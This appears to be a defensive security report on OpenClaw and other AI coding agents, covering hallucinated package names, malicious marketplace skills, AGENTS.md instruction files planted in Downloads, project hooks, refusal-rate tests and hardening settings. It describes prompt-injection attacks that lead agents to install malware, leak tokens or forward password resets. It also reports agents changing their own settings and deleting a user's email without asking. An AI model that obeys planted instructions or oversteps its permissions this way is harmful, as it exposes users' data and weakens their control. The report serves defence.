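Some AI code editors recommended extensions that didn't exist. Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* describes how Cursor, Windsurf, Google Antigravity and Trae inherited a list of recommended extensions from Microsoft's editor, VS Code. These editors get their extensions from Open VSX instead of Microsoft's marketplace, and nobody had registered some of the recommended names there. Anyone could have claimed one of those names and uploaded malware, which the editor would then have recommended to its users.

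Koi registered some of the names before an attacker could. Users installed its placeholder for PostgreSQL, a database program, more than 500 times. They expected a different extension and had no obvious reason to doubt a suggestion from their own editor. Cursor, Windsurf and Google have since fixed the problem.

### What marketplaces now check

ClawHub is stricter than it was in January. It accepts only certain file types, which keeps out ready-made programs and archives, and it blocks downloads of skills it has reviewed and judged malicious. Users can also report a skill, according to The Hacker News (2026). Blocking malicious skills helps beginners most because it requires nothing from them. But ClawHub rated 37.8% of the skills in the May collection suspicious. Users are supposed to review these skills before trusting them, which few beginners could do.

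Signing has been slower to arrive. In March 2026, OpenClaw installed skills without checking a signature or a checksum. At the end of May, signing was still a proposal at ClawHub, according to Koc and colleagues. It is unclear whether ClawHub has introduced it since, or whether OpenClaw now compares a skill's files with a checksum before using them.

Signing wouldn't have stopped ClawHavoc or the fake Paperclip skills, because the attackers were the publishers and could have signed their own work.

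Pinning, which means staying on one chosen version, would have protected people who installed the Paperclip copies before 11 July. But many skill installers fetch whatever is currently in the publisher's repository. Others record a version number without a checksum, so they can't detect whether the files under that number have been replaced. Updates can also add a request for another password or key without asking for the user's approval again.

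Other registries focus on who is publishing. The Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, removed unofficial contributors and added safeguards after Koi's report. The official MCP registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, lists servers whose code stays on npm, PyPI and similar services. Publishers must prove they control the GitHub account or web domain in a server's name. This makes it harder to impersonate a known company, but a criminal can still register a new domain and pass the check, and the registry leaves malware scanning to others.

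Trail of Bits advises organisations to avoid public marketplaces for sensitive work and give staff a small collection of reviewed skills. This suits non-experts because someone else does the checking, but most home users have no one to do it. They could install a skill that checks other skills, such as Koi's Clawdex, but ClawHavoc later included fake security scanners, so they would first have to make sure the scanner is genuine.

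A simpler precaution is to reject any skill whose setup instructions require downloading a program or pasting a command. This rule would exclude a few useful skills, since some legitimate ones need other software, but it would have blocked all 335 ClawHavoc skills in Koi's first count.

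## What changes when the agent does the installing?

A user can also leave the choice of software to the agent. Someone who wants help with invoices can ask OpenClaw for it, and the agent can find, install and start using a skill. The user may never see a web page, a command or the publisher's name. This keeps beginners away from fake installation pages, but the agent then decides which software to trust.

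### From a request to a skill

OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, a guide from early 2026, called the marketplace "beginner-friendly" and told readers they could search in plain language without knowing how the system works. A separate skill, *clawhub*, gave the agent instructions for fetching new skills "on the fly". Its example install command identified the skill only by name, without a publisher.

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, describe what happens when a user asks OpenClaw to install a skill. Each skill on ClawHub has a title for people to read and a unique identifier for software to use, and the two can differ a lot. The installation usually goes like this:

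1. OpenClaw gives the model ClawHub's instructions for installing skills.
2. The model turns the title in the user's request into an identifier.
3. The agent installs the skill with that identifier, or searches ClawHub for it.
4. If it searches, it installs the top result.

The agent could instead show the user several results and ask which one to install, but the researchers never saw this happen.

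Either route can lead to the wrong skill. The model may produce an identifier that belongs to somebody else or to nobody. Ranking first in search is weak evidence that a skill is the right one, because ClawHub ranks skills partly by descriptions their publishers write. For three skills with Chinese documentation, the right skill wasn't in the first ten results for an English request.

### Invented names

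Researchers knew about a similar problem before agents installed much software by themselves. Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting*, from June 2025, describes attackers registering package names that models invent while writing code. The attack worked if a programmer copied the code and installed the package, but an agent can do both without the programmer.

In July 2026, Spira and colleagues extended the idea to code repositories and skills, and called the attack HalluSquatting. The attacker finds wrong names that models tend to produce for popular software, registers one, and waits for agents to download from it.

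A GitHub address contains the names of the owner and the project. People often remember only the project, so the model has to supply the owner. The researchers tested this with six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and then tested skills with OpenClaw and two related agents, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw.

| Test | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten popular GitHub projects from 2025, six models without search | 6,000 | 92.4% named the wrong owner |
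| Five well-known projects from 2018 or earlier, same models | 3,000 | 0.9% named the wrong owner |
| 14 skills, OpenClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 140 | 90.7% led to an unregistered identifier |
| One very popular skill, OpenClaw with four models | 40 | 95% led to the same unregistered identifier |
| Three skills, all three agents with Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 94.4% led to an unregistered identifier |

The researchers think the models did well on older projects because those projects were in their training data. For the newer projects, 27% of the answers contained an owner's name that anyone could have registered.

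The skill results don't show how often an ordinary request would fail, because the researchers chose skills with the kinds of title they had already seen cause trouble. The models they tested were also no longer the newest by December 2026. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but people will keep publishing software after any model's training ends.

The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent downloaded from the wrong place and then carried out the harmful instructions it found there. Across six coding assistants, including Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot, the success rate ranged from 20% to 65%. For OpenClaw it ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the model and the type of attack.

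For safety, the researchers published only harmless copies of the skills and added the malicious parts on their own computer, so they didn't test whether ClawHub would have blocked a malicious version. ClawHub fairly pointed this out in its reply, though Trail of Bits got malicious test skills past ClawHub's scanners.

Searching first prevented most of the wrong downloads from GitHub. In 1,381 attempts with Cursor's command-line agent, 93.4% of those that began with a web search found the right project, against 0.9% of those that didn't. If *s* is the share of attempts that begin with a search, then:

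P(wrong project) = 0.066*s* + 0.991(1 − *s*)

The agent searched in 68% of the attempts and got about 36% of all attempts wrong. If it had always searched, the error rate might have fallen to 6.6%, assuming that searching would have worked equally well in the attempts where the agent skipped it. Even after searching, the agent made many errors on one project because its name was too similar to another project's.

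Agent makers can build in this step so users don't have to ask for it. The choice of model matters much less once the agent searches. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched in 73% of runs and never named a wrong owner. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in only 31% and was wrong in 71.5%, but it made no mistakes when it did search.

OpenClaw rejected the report as out of scope, because its security policy assumes that users trust the skills they install. That assumption is reasonable when users choose the malicious skill themselves, but here the user asked for a different one. GitHub replied that letting people register available names is normal. Anthropic and Cursor said the problem fell outside their reward programmes for security flaws. ClawHub accepted that invented names are a supply-chain risk and was considering reserving the riskiest ones.

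### Wrong names in genuine documentation

An agent can also install the wrong software because a company's own documentation is out of date. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes a scan of 6,214 domains belonging to large companies and defence contractors. Many of these sites publish text files for AI agents to read, and on 120 sites the files pointed to packages or domains that nobody had registered.

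The researchers registered a handful of those names and published test packages that contacted their server when they ran. Within an hour, they got a response from a computer at a Fortune 500 company, and later a few dozen more from other companies. Records of which programs had started the installations included the agents Claude, Codex and Hermes.

This is better evidence of real risk than a laboratory test, because the researchers hadn't asked anyone to install the packages. It doesn't give a failure rate, since nobody knows how many agents read the files and installed nothing.

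Text from strangers can also lead an agent to run unsafe software. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, the security company Tenet put a suggested command in a fake bug report, and agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's harmless test package.

### Instructions in the Downloads folder

AGENTS.md is a text file of instructions for coding agents. Developers put it in a project folder, and Codex reads it before starting work there. Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md, but since September 2026 it has also read AGENTS.md if the folder has no CLAUDE.md (Cornelißen, 2026, *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*).

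In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions for Codex to change its settings and install a known malicious npm package. Forever's monitoring software stopped the installation before any code ran.

Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever showed that a web page can save a file to Downloads without a click and choose the file's name and contents. But David (2026) points out in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that this doesn't show how the real file arrived. David also cites a test by the news site BleepingComputer, in which Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but showed a notification, while the Brave browser asked first.

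The attack on Codex works only under these conditions:

- The malicious file is in the Downloads folder.
- The user starts Codex in that folder and gives it a task.
- Codex trusts the folder, which it does once the user has worked there, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*.

A beginner could easily meet the last two conditions by asking an agent to tidy up old downloads.

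Forever reproduced the attack, and Codex ran the program specified in the file in more than 90% of attempts. Most tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator. The researchers ran the real package once, inside an isolated virtual machine. Codex first added a tool server to its settings, and starting that server ran the install command. Those settings apply to the whole computer, so later Codex sessions would run the command too, even in other folders.

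For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file, with instructions to change a setting so that the agent's requests, which include the user's login token, would go to a server the researchers controlled. Claude Code made the change about half the time. It normally asks the user to approve such a change, and it often refused. The two rates don't show how much safer Claude Code is than Codex, because the files and the attacks differed.

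All these rates come from Forever, which sells monitoring for AI agents. Forever also reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. Elsewhere in the same article, it reports that half of companies have employees who use such agents at all, so it is hard to know what Forever counted.

Forever is too generous to OpenAI and Anthropic when it argues that they have nothing to repair because their agents are supposed to follow these files. A file from a stranger's website shouldn't have the same authority as one the user wrote. An agent maker could exclude Downloads from the folders where its agent follows these files, and could stop the agent from changing its own settings without a separate approval. Gatekeeper and SmartScreen can't catch such a file, because they check programs and this is a text file.

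### Project settings that run commands

A project folder can also contain settings, which an agent may apply without the model making any decision. In *Caught in the Hook*, an investigation for the security company Check Point, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) found three ways an attacker could exploit this in Claude Code. Each required the victim to download the attacker's project and open it.

| Setting in the project | What happened | Anthropic's repair |
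|---|---|---|
| A hook, which runs a command at a set moment | The command ran as soon as the user trusted the folder, with no further question | A clearer warning, August 2025 |
| Automatic approval of MCP servers | A command ran before the user could answer the trust question | Servers wait for the user's approval, September 2025 |
| The address for requests to Claude | The user's secret key went to the attacker before the user answered | No requests until the user agrees, December 2025 |

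The second and third repairs fix errors in which Claude Code acted before getting permission. The first relies on users to understand a better warning, so it doesn't make someone safer if they click "Yes" because the agent won't start otherwise.

Datadog Security Labs' *Before The First Prompt* (2026) describes code in a project that can still run after the user trusts the folder but before they type a request. Attackers already use job interviews as a pretext, asking candidates to download a project and open it in their agent. Google Cloud reports a real case in which a folder labelled as a coding challenge contained a malicious Cursor settings file that security engines failed to detect for several days.

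### Approval prompts and allowlists

Having the agent ask before it installs anything works well if the user can recognise a bad choice, but an invented name usually looks like the one the user asked for. Most students in Cherubini and colleagues' experiment carried on despite an explicit warning, and a routine approval prompt doesn't include one.

An approval can also last too long. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* found that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI can keep trusting a folder after somebody changes the settings inside it. Mindgard wants approval to cover specific contents, so that the agent prompts the user again when a file that can run commands has changed. This would be only a small inconvenience for beginners, who rarely change such files themselves.

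By July 2026, OpenClaw required a review before it installed a risky skill from ClawHub, according to OpenClaw's *Skills*. If no person is at the keyboard, the install command needs an extra option confirming the review. An agent that writes its own commands could add this option itself unless another setting prevents it, so the confirmation is useful only if it comes from a person.

An allowlist limits the agent to pre-approved software. It blocks invented names if each entry gives the exact identifier and publisher, and the user doesn't have to judge anything during installation. But somebody has to maintain the list. PromptArmor's *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins* helps companies write such rules for Claude Code and Codex, and an administrator then enforces them. A home user has no administrator, and a list short enough to be safe may leave out the skill they want.

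NCC Group, a security company, warns that permission rules and sandboxes interact in ways that make it harder to understand what an agent is allowed to do, which is another problem for users who try to write their own rules.

### Linking names to publishers

A marketplace can also require the publisher's name in every install command. The examples in OpenClaw's documentation now include it, in the form `@owner/name`. This prevents confusion between two skills with the same name, but the agent still has to supply the right owner. GitHub addresses have always included the owner, and the models in the HalluSquatting study usually gave the wrong one.

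The owner's name also has to be genuine. In June 2026, the security company Manifold Security found 23 skills with names beginning "@OpenClaw/" or "@ClawHub/" that neither organisation had published. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) calls this scope squatting. DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, a machine-written news item, reports that 1,508 skills were examined, which must have been a small selection from ClawHub. It reports no evidence of malicious code, and says ClawHub tightened its naming rules and removed all 23 skills within two days.

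A fixed list that links each well-known name to its real publisher would solve more of the problem. The agent would look up the name instead of guessing, and ask the user only if the name wasn't listed. Spira and colleagues also suggest that platforms register likely wrong names themselves and redirect them to the right software. Their proposal to ban duplicate project names on GitHub seems less practical, because people legitimately keep copies of one another's projects under the same name.

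These lists would work without any effort from beginners, but they cover only software that somebody has already identified. They also wouldn't stop an attacker who takes over the real publisher's account.

### Can an agent check software better than its user?

Agents might make installation safer if they notice problems that beginners miss. The best evidence comes from *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026), which tested nine combinations of agent program and model, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Each agent was asked to set up software projects whose files contained a bad installation instruction, and succeeded only if it avoided or reported the problem before installing. The table shows the totals across all nine combinations.

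| Problem in the project files | Caught before installation |
|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a package name | 268 of 270 (99%) |
| Plausible respelling, such as a missing hyphen | 217 of 270 (80%) |
| Package from an unknown website | 30 of 90 (33%) |
| Unknown source hidden in a list of components | 25 of 90 (28%) |
| Version with a known security flaw | 0 of 270 (0%) |

The agents were very good at recognising obviously misspelled package names, and probably better than a beginner who has never seen the correct name. They were much worse at judging download sources. Bagmar and Saraf suspect that models' training data contains many warnings about misspelled packages but few about unusual download addresses, which companies often use for legitimate reasons.

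The study didn't include people, so it can't show whether agents check better than their users do. The closest comparison it cites is a study by Singla and others of 117,062 changes to software components. Agents chose versions with known flaws in 2.46% of cases, and human developers did so in 1.64%. A beginner might well do worse than both groups.

Choosing a strong model isn't enough, because the same model can catch an untrusted source in one tool and miss it in another. Claude Opus 4.8 caught one untrusted source in all 10 runs with Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 with Copilot CLI. Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested with a different source, caught the problem every time with Copilot CLI and never with Claude Code.

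Agents often have the knowledge to spot an unsafe package but don't apply it during installation. In one test, Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious package in all 10 runs. When the researchers then asked for a quick security review, it identified the package every time, but the malicious code had already run. Asking for a check before installation helped only with the problem named in the request, so a beginner would have to know what to ask about. Instructions to examine sources raised detection of the hidden source from 0% to 93% but did not improve detection of flawed versions.

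An agent that inspects suspicious software is also exposed to it. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* demonstrates an attack on Claude Code and Codex as they checked code for security flaws. In the HalluSquatting study, OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 was the only combination that fully inspected a skill's scripts before running them, and it still ran the malicious code in 4 of 10 attempts.

Bagmar and Saraf got better results from an ordinary program of about 400 lines. It intercepts the install command in Claude Code, checks the package's name, source and version against fixed rules, and blocks the command if any check fails. It caught 10 of the 11 attacks they tested, including the flawed versions that every agent had missed. Its name and source checks wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most popular Python packages.

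The researchers designed the program with these attacks in mind, so it would probably do worse against new ones. It also covers only one way of installing Python packages. It missed one attack, a misleading error message that suggested a package to install, but all nine combinations of agent and model had recognised that attack. Fixed rules and a model's judgement therefore work better together, and agent makers could supply both without asking the user to do anything. None of the four agent programs in the study included automatic checks like these.

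## Which settings make a new installation safer?

Even an authentic copy of an agent can do damage if it misreads a request or follows instructions in text from a stranger. The amount of damage depends largely on six settings: who can reach the control panel, whether that panel requires a login, who may message the agent, which commands need approval, which files the agent can open, and how it stores keys. Most beginners probably keep the default settings, so the defaults matter more than the other options available.

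### OpenClaw's defaults

OpenClaw's control panel is a web page that the Gateway serves. Anyone with full access to it can change the agent's settings and give the agent instructions.

| Setting | Default in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reach of the control panel | The same computer only, except in containers |
| Login | Required, with a token that setup creates |
| Direct messages from strangers | Most channels reply with a pairing code and don't process the message |
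| Commands on the user's computer | Run without approval |
| Files | Anything the user's account can open |
| Keys | Files in a hidden folder, with plain text allowed |

According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the Gateway normally listens on the loopback address, which only programs on the same computer can use. If the owner opens it to other machines, it won't start without a login. It also rejects blank passwords and sample passwords from the documentation.

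OpenClaw's *Security* adds that group chats must be on an allowlist, and someone must usually mention the agent by name. A few workplace channels trust every member by default. These rules control who can address the agent, but they don't screen the emails and web pages it reads.

OpenClaw loosened its default rule for running commands during 2026. Under *fix*, a code change made before the end of January, OpenClaw asked by default before running any command on the user's own computer that was not on an allowlist. In April, it changed the default to "YOLO mode", which runs commands without asking. OpenClaw's May documentation calls this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", because the product assumes one trusted operator. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* still listed the same default in November.

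This choice has some justification, since people who face constant prompts learn to click through them. But it relies on instructions coming from the operator, and an email can contain instructions too. According to OpenClaw, by September an agent with default access could also make permitted changes to its own configuration without asking.

KiloClaw, Kilo's version of OpenClaw, does the opposite and blocks all commands on the host computer until the user writes an allowlist, according to Kilo's *Exec Approvals*. Few beginners could write one, but many wouldn't need to, because plenty of household tasks don't require a terminal.

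OpenClaw includes two stricter presets. `openclaw exec-policy preset cautious` prompts the user to approve any command that isn't on the allowlist and blocks it if nobody answers. The `deny-all` preset blocks every command, which suits a beginner better because they don't have to judge which commands are safe. Neither preset works while the Gateway is running, and setup includes an option to keep it running in the background, so the user may have to find out how to stop it first.

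Since August, users have also been able to limit a single session, as OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* announced. OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* lists four levels:

- Read-only mode lets the agent read one folder and blocks commands.
- Guarded mode also lets it change files in that folder, and a person reviews commands that aren't on the allowlist.
- Workspace mode has the same folder limit, but a language model reviews the commands and a person serves as backup.
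- Full mode removes the folder limit.

OpenClaw does not restrict its file tools by default. A new session follows the general settings unless the user picks an access level, and existing sessions kept their old access after the August update.

The sandbox is off by default, according to OpenClaw's July documentation. Zheng and colleagues report instead that recent versions automatically run commands in a sandbox if the computer has the necessary software. But their own scan of a Linux installation found the sandbox off or not configured, so a beginner shouldn't assume it is on.

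In Anthropic's Claude Code, auto mode reduces the number of approval prompts. The settings file in a project folder can't turn this mode on, so a downloaded project can't loosen the rules that way.

Key storage has only partly improved since early 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance found tokens and keys in unencrypted text files. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* claims that OpenClaw kept every key in one file that every skill could read. This is an exaggeration, because OpenClaw's February documentation lists separate places for WhatsApp, Telegram and model logins. But the separation gave little protection, since malware running under the user's account could usually read them all.

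OpenClaw has since moved model logins into a database, but malware with the user's permissions can read that too. OpenClaw recommends encrypting the whole disk, which protects the data on a stolen laptop but doesn't stop an infostealer while the owner is logged in. OpenClaw's *Secrets management* describes a better option, which is to store the key elsewhere and put a reference to it in the configuration. This is optional, and a beginner is unlikely to set it up. Saved conversations can also contain passwords the user pasted in. OpenClaw automatically masks text that looks like a secret, but it may not recognise every kind.

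### Control panels on the open internet

In March 2026, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that hundreds of OpenClaw control panels were open to the internet. Zheng and colleagues recount that the panels leaked complete configuration files, including model keys and the tokens for chat accounts. Anyone who found such a panel could have used the owner's accounts without installing malware.

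The figure counts panels, so it doesn't measure how many owners suffered a break-in. Such counts also depend on what the scan looks for. A panel that is reachable from the internet but requires a login is much less dangerous than one that exposes its settings without one, yet a simple scan for reachable panels would count both.

An owner can expose a panel by trying to reach the agent from a phone, or by moving OpenClaw into a container, a sealed-off set of files and programs that shares the computer's operating system. In a container, OpenClaw listens on every network connection by default, because the host computer couldn't otherwise reach it. OpenClaw still requires a login, and the standard container doesn't open a port to the outside by itself. But if the owner opens one through Docker, the most common container program, ordinary firewall rules may not block it, so a container added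 for safety can leave the panel more exposed than before.

For access from a phone, OpenClaw recommends Tailscale, a service that joins a person's devices into a private network. The Gateway can then keep listening only on the loopback address.

### The one-click flaw

An early OpenClaw flaw let one click on a link send the agent's access token to an attacker, even when the panel was local and required a login. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) adds that visiting a malicious page could be enough. The attacker could then use the token to connect to the victim's Gateway, turn off the limits on the sandbox and commands, and run code on the victim's computer.

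Accepting connections only from the same computer (loopback) didn't help, because the victim's browser was on that computer and made the connection. A strict command policy didn't help either, because the attacker could use the stolen token to change the policy. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10.

The flaw came from a feature that OpenClaw added to help people connect to a remote machine, which let the panel read a Gateway address from a link. The same release made the allowlist the default for commands, but the new feature opened a way around that setting.

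OpenClaw released the fix in late January, a few days before the public disclosure, and no ordinary setting would have been a substitute for installing it. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* reported no confirmed widespread attacks, though researchers had shown that a malicious page could take over a Gateway within milliseconds.

### How often the model refuses

If the settings allow a harmful command, the model may still refuse to run it. Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, tested this with OpenClaw on a Mac. They gave six models the same 47 attack scenarios, including disguised commands, hidden instructions in files, malicious packages and attempts to gain administrator rights. Each scenario lasted up to three turns. The defence rate is the share of scenarios the system blocked.

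The researchers then repeated the test with an added safeguard of their own. It checked each command against an allowlist and known attack patterns, and held risky ones for human approval.

| Model | Blocked by OpenClaw and the model | Blocked with the extra layer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% |
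| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% |

Without the extra layer, this study's six results give an average defence rate of about 45%. Zheng and colleagues mistakenly cite the study for an average of 17% over all 47 scenarios. That figure covers only sandbox escapes, three scenarios in which the researchers asked the agent to open files outside its folder.

Even that figure needs care, because the "sandbox" was a folder the agent was supposed to stay in, and in the first round nothing stopped it from leaving. The result shows that models seldom refuse ordinary-looking file requests, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker could break out of a real container, where the operating system enforces the limit whatever the model does.

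In one scenario that resembles everyday use, the user asked for a summary of a file that contained hidden instructions to send private settings to an attacker. Claude and Qwen refused in both rounds, GPT's behaviour varied, and the other three models carried out the instructions both times. A single scenario can't rank models reliably, but the overall scores also differ widely. Switching from the weakest model to the strongest raised the defence rate by 66 percentage points, while the extra layer added between 2 and 17. No real users took part in the approval step, so the layer might be less effective at home, where people sometimes approve requests without reading them.

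These percentages don't describe a current installation. Shan and colleagues published them in March 2026, before OpenClaw stopped asking for approval by default, and all six models now have successors. In April, *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reported that ArkClaw, a related agent, stopped 144 of 205 attacks, or 70%. The two tests used different attacks, so their results don't show a trend.

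### Separate accounts and separate machines

No model refuses every attack, so it makes sense to limit what a misled agent can reach. Zheng and colleagues suggest running OpenClaw under a standard user account, on a separate device or in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system).

| Arrangement | What it protects | What stays exposed on the machine or network | Skill required |
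|---|---|---|---|
| Separate standard account | The system and other users' private files | Everything in the agent's account, and the home network | Creating an account and installing the agent there |
| Container | Files the owner hasn't shared with it | Shared folders, keys inside it and usually the network | Terminal commands, folders and ports |
| Virtual machine | The main system and its files | Shared folders, keys inside it and usually the network | Installing and updating a second system |
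| Spare computer | Files on the main computer | Anything left on the spare one, and the home network | Erasing and setting up a computer |
| Hosted agent | The user's own computers | Everything stored with the provider | Little beyond opening an account |

In all five arrangements, the agent can access any email account or calendar that the user connects. A virtual machine can stop an agent from reading the tax folder on a laptop, but not from deleting mail it has permission to delete. Zheng and colleagues overstate the isolation when they claim that a separate device or cloud machine creates "an effective air gap". An air gap means having no network connection, and an agent that sorts email needs one.

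A container isolates the agent less than a virtual machine does, because it shares the host's operating system, and a flaw in that system may let an attacker escape the container. Containers are also harder to set up than their reputation suggests. Docker's guide includes a block of Python code that rewrites OpenClaw's configuration file. openskynet, a project based on OpenClaw, describes a setup script that turns on the agent's sandbox only if the user first sets an option. If the sandbox setup fails, the script switches the sandbox off, so a user who asked for the sandbox but missed the message could end up running the agent without it.

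For someone who already owns a spare computer, running the agent on it is the easiest way to keep the agent well separated from personal data. This works only if the owner keeps personal accounts off that computer. OpenClaw advises companies that share an agent not to sign the agent's machine in to anyone's personal Apple or Google account or password manager, and the same advice makes sense at home. If the owner does sign in, the browser may copy their saved passwords to the spare computer.

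Hosted services require the least skill, but users have to trust another company. Some also need more technical work than "hosted" suggests. In the setup from E2B, which rents out cloud sandboxes, the Gateway has to accept network connections, and the web address includes the access token. Anyone who gets the full address could therefore get the token, so it is worth turning on device approval, which E2B offers as part of a "secure mode".

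Some protective setups also begin with the kind of installer that creates the risk. The earlier OpenShell installer, for example, could skip its own checksum test. Mintlify's *Security Guide* recommends Tailscale for safe remote access, and the first step is a curl command that fetches an install script. Tailscale is a reasonable choice, but a beginner who follows the guide has to trust one more script without reading it.

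### Automatic checks

The command `openclaw security audit` checks an installation for unsafe settings and can fix some of them. It comes with OpenClaw, so users don't have to trust another publisher. It treats a blank token as critical, warns about tokens shorter than 24 characters, and reports a list of dangerous switches. OpenClaw's February documentation told users to deal first with chats that were open to anyone while the agent had tools available.

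OpenClaw says the audit shows whether an installation has drifted from its defaults. This catches mistakes, but it helps less if a default is too permissive. OpenClaw's published list of dangerous settings that the audit reports doesn't include running commands without approval.

Exceptions made by another program can make the audit results harder to interpret. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's package for running OpenClaw, can turn off a check on new devices during local setup. NVIDIA's *Understand Gateway and Secret Controls* explains that the audit then lists this as an "accepted" finding. Listing the finding is better than hiding it, but a beginner can't easily tell whether accepting it was wise.

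Zheng and colleagues built a skill called Aegis4All for non-technical users. Typing "safe check" runs OpenClaw's own audit and extra checks, including on billing and backups, then gives a score out of 100. Typing two other phrases adds safety rules to the agent's instructions and shows repair guides. In the researchers' tests, the score rose from 58 to 76 on Linux and from 62.5 to 76.5 on Windows.

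The repairs left some serious problems in place. On Windows, the agent was running as an administrator, and the skill left it that way because moving to a new account would have shut down the Gateway. The fixes listed for Linux don't include turning on the sandbox or moving keys out of plain text.

One failure in the Linux scan may be a false alarm, although the researchers report none. The scan failed the installation for having no rule about direct messages, but most OpenClaw channels use pairing codes by default. If the tested version already had that default, the missing rule wasn't a danger.

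Ten people with no technical background also tried the skill. All 10 completed the scan and attempted at least one repair, and the average score rose from 67.75 to 83.30. Six finished every repair, all of them among the seven who understood the repair guides. The other three found the guides confusing. Participants rated the skill's usability at 63.5 out of 100, a little below the questionnaire's usual average of about 68. Their confidence in configuring an agent rose only from 2.4 to 2.9 on a five-point scale.

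This result is encouraging for a beginner's tool, but the evidence is limited. The study had no comparison group, and it measured success with the skill's own checklist. Nobody attacked the repaired installations to see whether they were harder to break into.

Aegis4All is also an add-on from ClawHub, so the user has to avoid fakes. It writes 146 lines of rules into files that the agent reads at the start of each session. The operating system doesn't enforce these rules, so they work only if the model follows them. Zheng and colleagues cite a study by Tan and others in which attacks that planted lasting instructions in an agent's files succeeded 95.5% of the time. Such an attack might also alter the safety rules. It is therefore better to run OpenClaw's built-in audit first. If OpenClaw added plain-language repair guides to the audit, beginners would have less need for a separate add-on.

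### An agent for email and a calendar

A person with one laptop might want an agent to label new email each morning and point out clashing appointments. The agent needs permission to read messages, add labels and view the calendar, but not to send or delete anything, open personal files or use the terminal. The order of the settings below is a judgement about how much protection each gives for the effort, since nobody seems to have measured this.

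| Order | Choice | Effort | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the local panel, login and pairing codes | None | Keeps strangers out of the controls |
| 2 | Allow reading and labelling, but not sending or deleting | A few minutes, if the email connection offers the choice | Prevents lost mail and forwarded secrets |
| 3 | Pick a model that resists hidden instructions | One choice during setup, perhaps at a higher price | Stops some attacks that arrive by email |
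| 4 | Block commands and limit file access | One session setting, or a command in the terminal | Protects the laptop |
| 5 | Use prepaid credit with automatic top-ups off | A few minutes | Caps the bill |
| 6 | Give the agent its own mailbox and a view-only calendar | Perhaps an hour | Keeps old and sensitive mail out of reach |
| 7 | Use a separate account or spare computer | Several hours | Protects other local files if the agent fails |
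| 8 | Use a container or virtual machine | The most, with continuing upkeep | Adds little for this task |

Limiting the agent's permissions comes early because it works even when the agent misunderstands a request. Zheng and colleagues describe a user who asked OpenClaw to organise and archive old email. The agent classed much of it as expired and deleted it without asking. They don't identify the user or the date, but the mistake is plausible. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) summarises an audit of 34 test cases in which OpenClaw passed 58.9% overall and none of those about misunderstood intentions. An agent using an account without permission to delete email can't make this mistake, whereas an instruction never to delete anything works only if the model follows it.

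Suppose a stranger sends an email with hidden instructions for the agent to find password-reset messages and pass them on. Pairing codes don't help, because the stranger is writing to the user's mailbox, not to the agent. A strong model may refuse. If it doesn't, blocking terminal commands stops it from uploading the messages that way, and denying it permission to send email stops it from forwarding them.

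The agent could still leak the text through a chat app. By default, an OpenClaw agent with the messaging tool can send messages to other conversations and services, so the user should restrict that tool or leave it off. The agent could also leak the text through a web browser, which it doesn't need for labelling email.

Read-only mode is the simplest way to carry out the fourth choice, if the email connection works in it. Some connections may need to run a command, and the user then has to allow that one program and keep the rest blocked. OpenClaw also publishes a "hardened baseline" that users can paste into the configuration file. It keeps the panel local and denies commands, file tools and automation. It would probably prevent the agent from running by itself every morning, and it leaves messaging tools available, so it doesn't fit this task without changes.

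Giving the agent a separate mailbox takes longer to set up but removes the most valuable target. The user can set the main account to forward ordinary mail and hold back password resets and messages from banks. The agent's labels will then appear only on the forwarded copies, which some people will find too inconvenient. Giving the agent view-only access to the calendar has no such drawback, because it only has to report clashes.

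After these steps, the user can run the built-in audit and repeat it after major updates. Anyone who stops using the agent should remove its access in their email and calendar accounts, because uninstalling OpenClaw from the laptop doesn't necessarily cancel the permissions those services have granted.

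## Who is responsible for a safe installation?

Someone who wants a safe email agent has to make several decisions, most of which the developer could make in advance by choosing different defaults. Registries, marketplaces, operating-system makers and advertising platforms could each prevent other kinds of harm. At present, the operator bears most of the harm, including lost files, stolen money and days spent replacing passwords.

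| Harm | Who could prevent it | Who pays now |
|---|---|---|
| Fake installer in a search ad | Advertising platform, by rejecting the ad; operating-system maker, by blocking the command | Operator, and any advertiser whose account the attacker hijacked |
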